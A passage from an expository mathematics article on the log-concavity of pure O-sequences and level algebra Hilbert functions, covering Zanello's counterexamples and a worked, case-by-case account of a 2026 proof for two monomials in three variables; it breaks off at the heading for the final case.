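| Three long boxes together | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 22 | 18 | 12 | 4 |

The full sequence is

1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 30, 27, 22, 18, 12, 4.

The sequence rises to 30 and then falls, so it is unimodal. Log-concavity fails only in degree 9, where 22² = 484 is less than 27 · 18 = 486.

### Two monomials in four variables

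With a fourth variable, one long box is enough. In degree 42, the smallest degree in Zanello's family for this case, the monomials are x¹⁴y¹⁴z¹⁴ and x³⁰y⁴z⁴w⁴. The second has 125 divisors in every degree from 12 to 30, because each of the exponents of y, z and w can take five values and the exponent of x then makes up the rest. In degree 29, x¹⁴y¹⁴z¹⁴ has 105 divisors, which is less than 125, so log-concavity fails there. The full sequence is

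1, 4, 10, 20, 35, 55, 78, 102, 125, 145, 162, 177, 191, 205, 220, 234, 247, 259, 270, 280, 287, 291, 292, 290, 285, 278, 269, 258, 245, 230, 216, 202, 187, 170, 150, 126, 100, 74, 50, 30, 16, 7, 2.

Log-concavity fails at 230 because 230² = 52,900 is less than 245 · 216 = 52,920. The other inner terms again satisfy the inequality.

For each further variable, Zanello multiplies the long monomial by that variable. Each multiplication doubles the level stretch, from 125 to 250, then 500 and so on, while the triangular number it has to exceed grows much more slowly. To get more monomials, Zanello changes which of the r variables has the large exponent, which gives up to r long boxes. Adding the monomial that supplies the triangular numbers brings the total to r + 1, where the proven failures in the table stop.

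### Why this method does not work for two monomials in three variables

If a long box in three variables has A and B points on its two shorter sides, its level stretch has height AB and ends A + B − 2 degrees before the top degree. The criterion requires three consecutive terms on the level stretch, so the middle term is at least A + B − 1 degrees before the top. The triangular number at that degree is at least (A + B)(A + B + 1)/2.

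The product AB is at most (A + B)²/4, which is less than half of that triangular number, so one long box, which gives type 2, never reaches the required height. Two long boxes, which give type 3, fall just short. If A = B, they add 2A², and the triangular number is at least 2A² + A. Three long boxes with A = B = 2 add 12, which exceeds 10, and these are the numbers in Zanello's counterexample of type 4.

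In four variables, the height of the level stretch is a product of three side lengths instead of two. This product grows faster than the triangular numbers, so a single box with long enough sides suffices.

This calculation explains only why one construction fails for type 2, while the 2026 proof rules out all of them. For type 3, only the weaker property of unimodality is known, which Boyle (2014) proved in *The unimodality of pure O-sequences of type three in three variables*.

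### Many monomials

Stanley's 1977 example (1, 505, 2065, 3395, 3325, 3493) fails log-concavity by a much wider margin. At the fifth term, 3325² = 11,055,625 is less than 3395 · 3493 = 11,858,735.

One construction of this sequence starts with fifteen variables and takes all 3,003 products of five different ones. Their divisors number 1, 15, 105, 455, 1365 and 3003 in degrees 0 to 5. The construction then adds 490 new variables and multiplies each by four of the original fifteen. Each new monomial contributes 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 further divisors in degrees 1 to 5, which are the products of its new variable with each divisor of the other four. The total is 455 + 490 · 6 = 3395 in degree 3, falls to 1365 + 490 · 4 = 3325 in degree 4, and rises to 3003 + 490 = 3493 in degree 5.

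Zanello conjectures that, in every codimension from 3 upwards, log-concavity fails for every large type. This seems plausible because so many monomials are available, but Zanello notes that there are few tools for passing from one type to the next. Adding a monomial to a failing example can restore log-concavity, because the new monomial may share divisors with those already present.

Zanello also asks for the type from which log-concavity always fails. If the conjecture is true and there are no gaps between the failing types, this threshold is 2 in every codimension of 4 or higher. In codimension 3, Zanello could only narrow it to 2, 3 or 4. The 2026 theorem excludes 2, so under the same assumptions the threshold is 3 or 4.

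*The Weak Lefschetz property and unimodality of Hilbert functions* (2024) includes a proof that the expected number of monomials in each degree of a random order ideal forms a log-concave sequence. In the random model, each monomial of a given degree becomes a maximal monomial with the same probability p. A monomial with N multiples in that degree then belongs to the order ideal with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and the expected number in each degree is the sum of these probabilities. This result is compatible with all the counterexamples above, since the averages can be log-concave even if a few exceptional sets give sequences that are not.

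### The larger question about level algebras

The 2026 theorem covers only the level algebras of codimension 3 and type 2 that come from two monomials. Tsoukalas and colleagues state this restriction to pure O-sequences in the theorem itself, but their supplement puts the theorem under the heading "Log-Concavity of Hilbert Sequences", which could suggest a broader result.

Some level sequences of codimension 3 and type 2 do not come from monomials. One is 1, 3, 6, 10, 6, 2, the compressed sequence of socle degree 5. To get 10 in degree 3, two monomials of degree 5 would need x³, y³ and z³ among their divisors, but each monomial can be divisible by at most one of these cubes. The sequence is log-concave by Iarrobino's theorem on compressed sequences. For many other sequences between the monomial and the compressed ones, nobody has proved log-concavity.

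The difference between monomials and general polynomials already matters for type 3. Zanello's counterexample for level algebras uses one general polynomial and two sums of powers of linear forms. A sum of six such powers gives a level stretch of height 6, which ends two degrees before the top. The level stretch of a long monomial box that ends there has height at most 4. Two stretches of height 6 add 12, again more than 10. In degree 10 the full sequence is

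1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 27, 22, 18, 9, 3.

This sequence contains the same three terms, 27, 22 and 18, as the example with four monomials, so it fails log-concavity by the same arithmetic. With type 2, only one sum of powers is available. Its level stretch is never higher than the triangular number at the point where the stretch ends, but it would have to exceed the middle term, which is larger and lies further from the top. So this construction cannot decide the open case either.

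In codimension 4, general level algebras fail even with type 1, where monomials never do. Besides the example with 56, 63 and 71, Iarrobino gave the symmetric sequence

1, 4, 10, 20, 35, 56, 84, 120, 165, 175, 186, 198, 211, 225, 240, 225, …, 4, 1.

After 165, the sequence rises by 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. These growing steps break log-concavity in degrees 9 to 13. In degree 9, for instance, 175² = 30,625 is less than 165 · 186 = 30,690. Zanello then adds the 28th power of a general linear form, which raises every term from degree 9 onwards by 1. The resulting sequence has type 2 and is still not log-concave.

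General level sequences can also be non-unimodal in cases where pure O-sequences cannot. Zanello (2006), in *A non-unimodal codimension 3 level h-vector*, gave the first known example in codimension 3, the sequence 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 27, 27, 28. It has socle degree 9, and Boyle later proved that every pure O-sequence in three variables with socle degree at most 9 is unimodal, so no set of monomials can produce it.

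For codimension 3 and type 2, Zanello lists five further problems about general level algebras:

- Are all the Hilbert functions unimodal, as they are for two monomials?
- Is hᵢ ≤ hₑ₋ᵢ throughout the first half? Zanello expects a positive answer but has tried several times without finding a proof.
- Do the first differences over the first half form an O-sequence? Zanello finds it reasonable to expect this too. Even the weaker statement that the first half never falls lacks a proof.
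- If two of these functions differ in only one degree, does every whole number between the two values also occur? Zanello conjectured this for all level algebras in 2009. Nobody has found a counterexample, unlike for the corresponding conjecture about pure O-sequences.
- Is the list of possible functions the same over every field? Zanello knows of no Hilbert function that is level in one characteristic but not in another.

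Zanello does not predict whether log-concavity itself holds for these algebras.

The problem about first differences is connected to the well-known question of whether all Gorenstein algebras of codimension 3 have the weak Lefschetz property in characteristic zero. If they do, the first differences in type 2 form an O-sequence, and Iarrobino's argument then proves log-concavity over the first half. Zanello sees no consensus among specialists about the answer. *Artinian Gorenstein algebras with binomial Macaulay dual generator* (2025) still poses it as a question, but answers it positively for algebras that come from a polynomial with two terms.

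Even a positive answer for all Gorenstein algebras would not settle the second half of the sequence. The 2026 proof handles that half for two monomials with explicit formulas for the number of divisors in a box. No comparable formula is known for the derivatives of two arbitrary polynomials.

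## The proof, first part: splitting the sequence into two boxes

The supplement by Tsoukalas and colleagues includes a written version of the proof, about six pages long, that uses only whole numbers and inequalities. The first part expresses the sequence as a sum of two box counts, then narrows down where log-concavity could fail.

The proof treats every degree in the same way, so it also reproves the known part, the ascent. It uses neither the earlier theorems about the ascent nor the weak Lefschetz property.

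A slightly longer example than xy²z² and x³yz shows all the steps. Let m₁ = x²y³z⁴ and m₂ = x⁵y²z², both of degree e = 9, with exponent triples (2,3,4) and (5,2,2).

### Choosing the order of the two monomials

Subtracting the exponents of m₂ from those of m₁ gives three differences, which in the example are −3, 1 and 2. The differences always add up to zero because the monomials have the same degree, and they are not all zero because the monomials are different. So at least one difference is negative and at least one is positive. Since there are only three, one of the two signs occurs exactly once.

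If the negative sign occurs once, as in the example, the order is already right. If only the positive sign occurs once, we swap the names m₁ and m₂, which reverses all the signs. If one difference is zero, the other two have opposite signs and either order works. In every case, m₂ then has a larger exponent than m₁ in exactly one variable, and its exponents in the other two are at most those of m₁. We can rename the variables so that the one where m₂ has the larger exponent is x.

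With four variables this can fail, because two differences can be positive and two negative. The simplest example is xy and zw. The divisors of zw that do not divide xy are z, w and zw. They do not form a shifted box, because a shifted box has a member that divides all the others, and neither z nor w divides the other. The four-variable pair that Zanello used as a counterexample, x¹⁴y¹⁴z¹⁴ and x³⁰y⁴z⁴w⁴, has the same pattern. The second monomial has the larger exponents in x and w, and the first has the larger ones in y and z.

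### The divisors that m₂ adds

The total number of divisors is the number of divisors of m₁ plus the number of divisors of m₂ that do not divide m₁. A divisor of m₂ has exponents of y and z at most those of m₂, which are at most those of m₁, so it fails to divide m₁ only when its exponent of x is larger than that of m₁.

Write m₁(x) for the exponent of x in m₁, and let c = m₁(x) + 1, the smallest exponent of x that no divisor of m₁ can have. The new divisors are therefore exactly the divisors of m₂ in which x has exponent at least c.

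In the example c = 3. The new divisors have 3, 4 or 5 as their exponent of x, and 0, 1 or 2 as their exponents of y and z, so there are 27 of them. Dividing each of them by x³ lowers the exponent of x to 0, 1 or 2, and the results are precisely the divisors of x²y²z². For example, x⁴yz² becomes xyz². In general, dividing by the power of x with exponent c turns the new divisors into the box of a smaller monomial, which the supplement calls M_red:

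M_red = (m₂(x) − c, m₂(y), m₂(z)).

The first exponent cannot be negative, because m₂(x) is larger than m₁(x). In the example, M_red is (2,2,2), which happens to be the greatest common divisor of m₁ and m₂.

The division lowers every degree by c, so the box of M_red enters the count c degrees late. Let H(d) be the number of monomials of degree d in the whole order ideal, and f(d) the number that divide m₁. Let g(d) be the number of divisors of M_red of degree d − c, which is zero when d is less than c. Then

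H(d) = f(d) + g(d).

| Degree d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(d), from (2,3,4) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| g(d), from (2,2,2), three degrees late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| H(d) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

The boxes of m₁ and m₂ have 60 and 54 points and share 27, so their union has 60 + 54 − 27 = 87 points. This matches the total from the split, 60 + 27 = 87.

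Both rows end in degree 9 because m₁ and m₂ have equal degrees, and this is where the proof uses that assumption. The degree of M_red is the degree of m₂ minus c, so after the shift its box ends in the degree of m₂, which is also the degree of m₁. The splitting itself works for any two monomials in three variables, as long as neither divides the other.

However, the first row is symmetric about degree 4.5 and the second about degree 6. From degree 5 to degree 6, f falls from 11 to 9 while g still rises from 6 to 7. Such opposite movements can prevent a sum from being log-concave.

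### The splitting was already known

Tsoukalas and colleagues list "a nontrivial reformulation of the Hilbert function" among the ingredients of the proof. The splitting formula comes from the 2010 memoir by Boij and colleagues, who also used the fact that when the exponents in each of three pairs are compared, one comparison must go in the opposite direction from the other two.

Boij and colleagues derived the formula from the ideal of missing monomials. In the example, this ideal has the generators x⁶, x³y³, x³z³, y⁴ and z⁵. The first three are x³ multiplied by each of x³, y³ and z³, which are the smallest powers of the variables that do not divide M_red. The other two, y⁴ and z⁵, are the smallest powers of y and z that do not divide m₁. We can therefore read both boxes and the shift between them from the generators.

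They also proved a converse. If we choose two boxes and a shift so that the corresponding monomials m₁ and m₂ have equal degree, then the sum of the two box counts is a pure O-sequence. Equal degree means that m₂ gains as much in x as it loses in y and z together. In the example, the gain is 3 and the losses are 1 and 2. The log-concavity theorem therefore applies to all sums of two box counts that meet this condition.

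Their proof of the weak Lefschetz property continues with linear algebra and ends with the determinant of a matrix of binomial coefficients. The 2026 proof instead works with the numbers f(d) and g(d) and examines how much their increments can change from one degree to the next.

### Second differences of one box

The first difference of a sequence F is the change from one term to the next, ΔF(t) = F(t) − F(t−1). The second difference is the change in that change:

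Δ²F(t) = ΔF(t) − ΔF(t−1) = F(t) − 2F(t−1) + F(t−2).

Terms before degree 0 count as zero. If Δ²F(t) is positive, the graph of the sequence bends upwards at degree t − 1, so a rise gets steeper there or a fall gets gentler. The last three terms of f are 6, 3, 1, which change by −3 and then −2, so the second difference is 1.

There is a general formula for the second differences of a box count. Take a monomial with exponents (i, j, k), and let h(t) be the number of its divisors of degree t. As in the case of xy²z², these numbers are the coefficients of the product

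(1 + q + … + qⁱ)(1 + q + … + qʲ)(1 + q + … + qᵏ).

Multiplying the first factor by 1 − q makes all its middle terms cancel and leaves 1 − qⁱ⁺¹. The same happens with the other two, so the product equals

(1 − qⁱ⁺¹)(1 − qʲ⁺¹)(1 − qᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − q)³.

Multiplying a polynomial by 1 − q also replaces each coefficient with its difference from the one before. To get second differences, we therefore multiply by 1 − q twice, which cancels two of the three factors in the denominator. Dividing by the remaining factor undoes one round of differences, so it produces running totals. Hence Δ²h(t) is the sum of the numerator's coefficients up to the power t.

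For (2,3,4) the numerator is

(1 − q³)(1 − q⁴)(1 − q⁵) = 1 − q³ − q⁴ − q⁵ + q⁷ + q⁸ + q⁹ − q¹².

The running total starts at 1 and drops to 0, −1 and −2 in degrees 3, 4 and 5. It then rises to −1, 0 and 1 in degrees 7, 8 and 9, and returns to 0 in degree 12. For (2,2,2), the numerator is (1 − q³)³ = 1 − 3q³ + 3q⁶ − q⁹. The running total is 1 in degrees 0 to 2, −2 in degrees 3 to 5, and 1 in degrees 6 to 8. Shifting these values by three degrees gives the second differences of g.

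| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ²f(t) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Δ²g(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Δ²H(t) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −2 | 2 |

For general exponents the numerator has eight terms, and adding them up to the power t gives

Δ²h(t) = 1 − S + P − T.

Here S is the number of exponents among i, j and k that are smaller than t. P is the number of pairwise sums i + j, i + k and j + k that are at most t − 2. T is 1 if i + j + k is at most t − 3, and 0 otherwise.

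The supplement derives the same formula without a generating function. It counts the possible pairs of exponents for two of the variables, includes the third variable, and then takes differences.

### The lower and the upper range

The formula shows that the second difference of a box count is never more than 1. If a pairwise sum is at most t − 2, both of its exponents are smaller than t. P can therefore be positive only if S is at least 2, and it can exceed 1 only if S is 3. This leaves few combinations:

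| Exponents smaller than t (S) | Pairwise sums at most t − 2 (P) | Δ²h(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | −1 or 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | −2, −1, 0 or 1 |

The last row is for T = 0. Once T = 1, all three pairwise sums are already small enough, so the value is 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0.

The second difference is therefore 1 in exactly two ranges:

- **Lower range:** t is at most every exponent.
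- **Upper range:** t is at least every pairwise sum plus 2, and at most i + j + k + 2.

For (2,3,4), the smallest exponent is 2, so the lower range is 0 to 2. The largest pairwise sum is 3 + 4 = 7 and the total is 9, so the upper range is 9 to 11. For g, the ranges are those of (2,2,2) moved up three degrees, which gives 3 to 5 and 9 to 11. The upper ranges extend two degrees past the end of the sequence, where the counts are zero, but log-concavity only involves degrees up to e.

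We can see the ranges geometrically by plotting the divisors by their exponents. Those of degree t lie on a plane that slices through the box. Near the corner (0,0,0) the slice is a full triangle, so the counts are triangular numbers and each increase is one larger than the last. Near the opposite corner the same triangles appear in reverse order, and each drop is one smaller than the last. Between the corners the faces of the box cut pieces off the triangle, and the difference between successive counts no longer grows.

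In the lower range this gives exact values:

h(t) = (t + 1)(t + 2)/2 and Δh(t) = t + 1.

In the upper range, with n = i + j + k for the degree of the monomial, they are

h(t) = (n + 1 − t)(n + 2 − t)/2 and Δh(t) = −(n + 2 − t).

The formula for h in the upper range also holds in the two degrees just below that range, and the formula for Δh also holds in the one degree just below it. For (2,3,4), where n = 9, the formula for h gives the counts 6, 3 and 1 in degrees 7, 8 and 9.

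Since H is the sum of f and g, its second difference is at most 1 + 1 = 2. This is a tighter bound than the more obvious count gives, which adds the boxes of m₁ and m₂ and subtracts their overlap. The second difference of a box count can be as low as −2, so subtracting the overlap only gives an upper bound of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

The bound of 1 for a single box also depends on having three variables. In four variables the counts can begin 1, 4, 10, 20, 35, with second differences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and with larger exponents the second differences can grow without limit.

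### The identity behind the proof

The next step connects these bends with log-concavity. Fix a degree d between 0 and e, and write a for H(d−1), δ for ΔH(d) and s for Δ²H(d+1). The next two terms of the sequence are

H(d) = a + δ and H(d+1) = a + 2δ + s,

because the step after δ is δ + s. Now multiply out:

(a + δ)² − a(a + 2δ + s) = a² + 2aδ + δ² − a² − 2aδ − as = δ² − as.

In the original notation,

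H(d)² − H(d−1) · H(d+1) = ΔH(d)² − H(d−1) · Δ²H(d+1).

Log-concavity in degree d means that the left-hand side is not negative. On the right-hand side, the square is never negative and neither is H(d−1). So if Δ²H(d+1) is zero or negative, the inequality holds at once. Because the second difference of H is at most 2, only two cases remain, and the proof has to establish one inequality for each:

- If Δ²H(d+1) = 1, then H(d−1) ≤ ΔH(d)².
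- If Δ²H(d+1) = 2, then 2H(d−1) ≤ ΔH(d)².

These inequalities are equivalent to log-concavity in the degrees concerned. They require the sequence to be steep wherever it bends upwards. For instance, if it bends upwards by 1 just after a term of 100, the next term must be at least 10 higher or lower.

The example has eight inner degrees, and only three of them need checking:

| d | H(d−1) | ΔH(d) | Δ²H(d+1) | ΔH(d)² − H(d−1) · Δ²H(d+1) |
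|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | −1 | 16 + 10 = 26 |
| 5 | 14 | 3 | −4 | 9 + 56 = 65 |
| 6 | 17 | −1 | −3 | 1 + 51 = 52 |
| 7 | 16 | −4 | −2 | 16 + 32 = 48 |
| 8 | 12 | −6 | 2 | 36 − 24 = 12 |

The last column agrees with a direct calculation. In degree 8, for instance, 6² − 12 · 2 = 12. In degree 6, where the contributions of the two boxes change in opposite directions and the sequence changes by only 1, the inequality holds easily because the sequence bends strongly downward.

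### Why one box is easy and two are not

For a single box, the identity and the two ranges prove log-concavity. The sequence bends upwards by at most 1, and only where its terms are triangular numbers. If d + 1 is in the lower range, the required inequality is d(d + 1)/2 ≤ (d + 1)², which is true. If d + 1 is in the upper range, let r = n + 2 − d. The sequence falls by r in degree d, and the previous term is r(r + 1)/2. This is at most r² whenever r ≥ 1, and r ≥ 3 in every inner degree.

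In both ranges the preceding term is at most a little over half the square of the step. A second box can close this gap, because it adds its own count to the preceding term but may add nothing to the step. This is why Zanello's example with four monomials in three variables is not log-concave. In degree 9 the long boxes raise the preceding term from 15 to 27, while the square of the step stays at 25.

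The sequence given by two monomials in three variables can fail to be log-concave in the same way if their degrees differ. Take x³y³z³, of degree 9, and x⁹yz, of degree 11. In degrees 7, 8 and 9 the first has 6, 3 and 1 divisors, and the second has 4 each time. They have no common divisors in these degrees, so the totals are 10, 7 and 5. These fall by 3 and then by 2, so their second difference is 1. With that second difference, log-concavity fails when the first term is larger than the square of the first drop. Here 10 is larger than 3² = 9, and 7² = 49 is less than 10 · 5 = 50.

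The splitting, the bound on the second difference and the identity also apply to this pair, so they are not enough to prove the theorem. The rest of the proof has to use the fact that the two boxes end in the same degree.

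## The proof, second part: the five cases

For each degree d between 0 and e, the proof still has to show that H(d−1) ≤ ΔH(d)² if Δ²H(d+1) = 1, and that 2H(d−1) ≤ ΔH(d)² if Δ²H(d+1) = 2. The second difference of H is the sum of the second differences of f and g, each of which is at most 1. A sum of 1 must therefore be 1 + 0 or 0 + 1, and a sum of 2 must be 1 + 1.

Tsoukalas and colleagues label these possibilities A (f has second difference 1 and g has 0), B (the reverse) and C (both have 1). In A and B, the box with second difference 1 can be in its lower range, near the start of its counts, or in its upper range, near the end, which gives cases A1, A2, B1 and B2. In C, both boxes must be in their upper range, so C is the fifth case.

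| Case | Second difference 1 | Range | Example (m₁, m₂) | d | H(d−1), H(d), H(d+1) | Inequality to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | f only | lower | (2,3,4), (5,2,2) | 1 | 1, 3, 6 | 1 ≤ 2² |
| A2 | f only | upper | (2,3,2), (3,2,2) | 6 | 9, 5, 2 | 9 ≤ 4² |
| B1 | g only | lower | (2,3,4), (5,2,2) | 2 | 3, 6, 10 | 3 ≤ 3² |
| B2 | g only | upper | (0,3,4), (3,2,2) | 6 | 9, 5, 2 | 9 ≤ 4² |
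| C | both | upper | (2,3,4), (5,2,2) | 8 | 12, 6, 2 | 2 · 12 ≤ 6² |

### Four facts about one box

The proof uses four facts about h(t), the number of degree-t divisors of a monomial m with exponents (i, j, k) and degree n = i + j + k. Tsoukalas and colleagues list them without proof, as elementary consequences of the box count. They follow from two observations. First, there are (t + 1)(t + 2)/2 monomials of degree t in three variables. Second, h(t) = h(n − t), because if u divides m, then so does m/u, and this pairs the divisors of degree t with those of degree n − t.

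First, in the lower range every monomial of degree t divides m, so h(t) = (t + 1)(t + 2)/2 and Δh(t) = t + 1. Second, if t lies between the largest pairwise sum of exponents and n, then n − t is at most the smallest exponent. By symmetry, h(t) = (n + 1 − t)(n + 2 − t)/2 in this range, and Δh(t) = −(n + 2 − t) starting one degree above that sum.

The third fact is an upper bound that holds in every degree. A box cannot have more divisors of degree n − t than there are monomials of that degree, so by symmetry

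h(t) ≤ (n + 1 − t)(n + 2 − t)/2 for every t.

For (2,3,4), the bound in degree 6 is 4 · 5/2 = 10, and the actual count is 9. The missing monomial is x³, which has the right degree but does not divide x²y³z⁴.

The fourth fact is that a box count does not rise past its midpoint, meaning that Δh(t) ≤ 0 whenever 2t ≥ n + 1. The counts of one box are log-concave, so they never rise again after falling, and they are symmetric about n/2. When 2t ≥ n + 1, degree t is at least as far from n/2 as degree t − 1, so its count is no larger.

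To apply these facts to f and g, let

r = e − d + 2.

Since d is less than e, r is at least 3. (Tsoukalas and colleagues use ρ = e − d, so r is their ρ + 2.) Because both boxes end in degree e, the same r works for both. In degree d, neither f nor g is larger than r(r − 1)/2. If d + 1 is in the upper range of f, then

f(d−1) = r(r + 1)/2, f(d) = r(r − 1)/2 and Δf(d) = −r,

and the same formulas hold for g if d + 1 is in its upper range.

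### Case A1: the first box near its start

Here d + 1 is at most every exponent of m₁, including m₁(x), which is less than c, the degree where g begins. So g is still zero, and H has the same terms as f. The inequality is then d(d + 1)/2 ≤ (d + 1)², already proved for a single box near its start. For (2,3,4) and (5,2,2) with d = 1, it is 1 ≤ 4.

### Case A2: the first box near its end

In this case the two boxes overlap in degree, and the second could cause trouble. The first box alone satisfies the inequality, because its previous term is r(r + 1)/2 and the square of its drop is r². The difference between these two numbers is

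r² − r(r + 1)/2 = r(r − 1)/2.

If g(d − 1) = g(d), then g adds nothing to the drop, and g(d) must be at most this difference. This holds because r(r − 1)/2 is also the upper bound for g(d).

If g falls, the inequality becomes easier to satisfy. Write u for the size of its fall, so that Δg(d) = −u. Then g(d−1) = g(d) + u, and

H(d−1) ≤ r(r + 1)/2 + r(r − 1)/2 + u = r² + u.

H falls by r + u in total, so

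ΔH(d)² − H(d−1) ≥ (r + u)² − r² − u = u(2r + u − 1).

This is not negative as long as u is not negative.

So the proof has to rule out that g is still rising. If d < c, then g(d−1) and g(d) are both zero and u = 0. Otherwise the upper range of f gives two inequalities that involve x, namely d ≥ m₁(x) + m₁(y) + 1 and d ≥ m₁(x) + m₁(z) + 1. Their sum is

2d ≥ e + m₁(x) + 2 = e + c + 1.

Subtracting 2c from both sides gives 2(d − c) ≥ (e − c) + 1. Since M_red has degree e − c, this means that d − c is past the midpoint of its box, so g does not rise, by the fourth fact.

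For (2,3,2) and (3,2,2), both of degree 7, we have c = 3 and M_red = (0,2,2). The counts are:

| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, from (2,3,2) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| g, from (0,2,2), three degrees late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

At d = 6, r = 3. The first box falls by 3, from 6 to 3, and the second by u = 1, from 3 to 2. H therefore falls by 4, and 4² = 16 exceeds H(5) = 9 by 7. The general estimate gives a margin of at least u(2r + u − 1) = 6. The actual margin is larger by 1 because g(6) = 2 is 1 below its upper bound of 3.

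When u = 0, the estimate guarantees no margin. This can happen when the second box is long and thin, as in Zanello's counterexamples for other codimensions and types. For example, x⁴y⁴z⁴ and x¹⁰yz both have degree 12. With d = 9, f takes the values 15, 10, 6 while g stays at 4, so the totals are 19, 14, 10. The drop is r = 5, and r² = 25 exceeds 19 by 6. By Zanello's criterion, adding a constant to three consecutive triangular numbers preserves log-concavity exactly when the constant is at most the middle number. Here the middle number is f(d) = r(r − 1)/2, so the upper bound for g(d) is the same condition. In three variables, a single box that ends in degree e always satisfies it.

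### The shift step for case B

In case B, the second difference in degree d + 1 comes from g. Tsoukalas and colleagues first move the inequality up by one degree. Let D = d + 1. They show that if Δ²H(D) = 1, it is enough to prove

H(D) ≤ ΔH(D)².

The reason is that both sides change by the same amount. A second difference of 1 means that ΔH(d) = ΔH(D) − 1. Going back two terms from H(D) then gives

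H(d−1) = H(D) − ΔH(D) − ΔH(d) = H(D) − 2ΔH(D) + 1.

Squaring ΔH(D) − 1 gives

ΔH(d)² = ΔH(D)² − 2ΔH(D) + 1.

The same quantity, −2ΔH(D) + 1, has been added on both sides, so the margin in the inequality is unchanged.

We can also see this by reading the proof's main identity from right to left. If we start from H(d+1) and work backwards, the same multiplication gives

H(d)² − H(d−1) · H(d+1) = ΔH(d+1)² − H(d+1) · Δ²H(d+1).

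This version holds for any second difference. Log-concavity treats the two neighbours of H(d) alike, so we may measure the bend from either side.

### Case B1: the second box near its start

Here D − c is at least 0 and at most every exponent of M_red. Let q = D − c + 1, which is at least 1. By the first fact,

g(D) = q(q + 1)/2 and Δg(D) = q.

The proof then needs Δf(D) = c and f(D) ≤ c(D + 1). Both depend on first showing that D ≤ m₁(y) and D ≤ m₁(z).

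To show this, we use the formula Δ²f(D) = 1 − S + P − T, where S counts the exponents of m₁ smaller than D, P counts the pairwise sums that are at most D − 2, and T is 1 if the total degree is at most D − 3 and 0 otherwise. Since D ≥ c = m₁(x) + 1, the exponent of x is smaller than D, so S is at least 1. The pairwise sums that include the exponent of x are too large to count towards P. For example, D − c ≤ m₂(y) ≤ m₁(y) gives m₁(x) + m₁(y) ≥ D − 1. It follows that T is 0. If m₁(y) + m₁(z) were at most D − 2, then all three exponents would be smaller than D, and the formula would give 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. But Δ²f(D) is 0 in case B, so P = 0 and S = 1, which means that only the exponent of x is smaller than D.

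We count the divisors of m₁ of degree D by their exponent of x, which runs from 0 to c − 1. If this exponent is a, the exponents of y and z can be any two non-negative integers that add up to D − a, which gives D − a + 1 choices. Each of the c values of a therefore contributes at most D + 1 divisors, so f(D) ≤ c(D + 1). Each value of a also contributes one more divisor in degree D than in degree D − 1, so Δf(D) = c.

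Tsoukalas and colleagues instead prove the bound on f(D) by showing that the second difference of f is never negative from degree 1 to degree D, which means the first differences never decrease. Since f(D) is the sum of D + 1 first differences, it is at most D + 1 times the last one.

Together the two boxes give ΔH(D) = c + q, which equals D + 1, and

H(D) ≤ c(c + q) + q(q + 1)/2.

Subtracting this from the square of c + q leaves

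ΔH(D)² − H(D) ≥ cq + q(q − 1)/2,

which is positive. The shift step then proves the inequality in degree d.

For (2,3,4) and (5,2,2) with d = 2, we have D = 3, c = 3 and q = 1. In degree 3, f rises from 6 to 9 and g rises from 0 to 1. So H(3) = 10, ΔH(3) = 4, and the margin is 16 − 10 = 6. In degree 2, the same margin is 3² − 3 = 6. The general estimate guarantees a margin of only 3, because it allows for 12 divisors of m₁ when there are 9.

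### Case B2: the second box near its end

Now D − c is in the upper range of M_red. Let s = e − D + 2. The second fact gives

g(D) = s(s − 1)/2 and Δg(D) = −s,

and the upper bound gives f(D) ≤ s(s − 1)/2. It remains to check that f is not rising.

The box of m₁ has its midpoint at e/2, and the counts of g have theirs at (e + c)/2, which is later. So if g is far enough past its own midpoint, f is past its midpoint too. The proof confirms this by adding the three inequalities that define the upper range of M_red. Each exponent occurs in two of the pairwise sums, so

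3(D − c) ≥ 2(e − c) + 6.

Multiplying by 2/3 gives 2(D − c) ≥ (e − c) + 4, so 2D ≥ e + c + 4. This is more than the e + 1 that the fourth fact requires, so Δf(D) ≤ 0.

H therefore falls by at least s in degree D, and

H(D) ≤ s(s − 1) ≤ s² ≤ ΔH(D)².

The shift step again carries the result back to degree d.

For (0,3,4) and (3,2,2), c is 1 and M_red is (2,2,2). The counts are:

| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
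|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, from (0,3,4) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| g, from (2,2,2), one degree late | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

At d = 6 we have D = 7 and s = 2. From degree 6 to degree 7, g falls by 2 and f by 1, so the inequality in degree 7 is 2 ≤ 3², with a margin of 7. In degree 6 it is 9 ≤ 4², again with a margin of 7.

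The last three terms are 9, 5, 2, as in the example for A2, but the contributions of f and g are swapped. Here f contributes 3, 2, 1 and g contributes 6, 3, 1.

### Case C: both boxes near their ends

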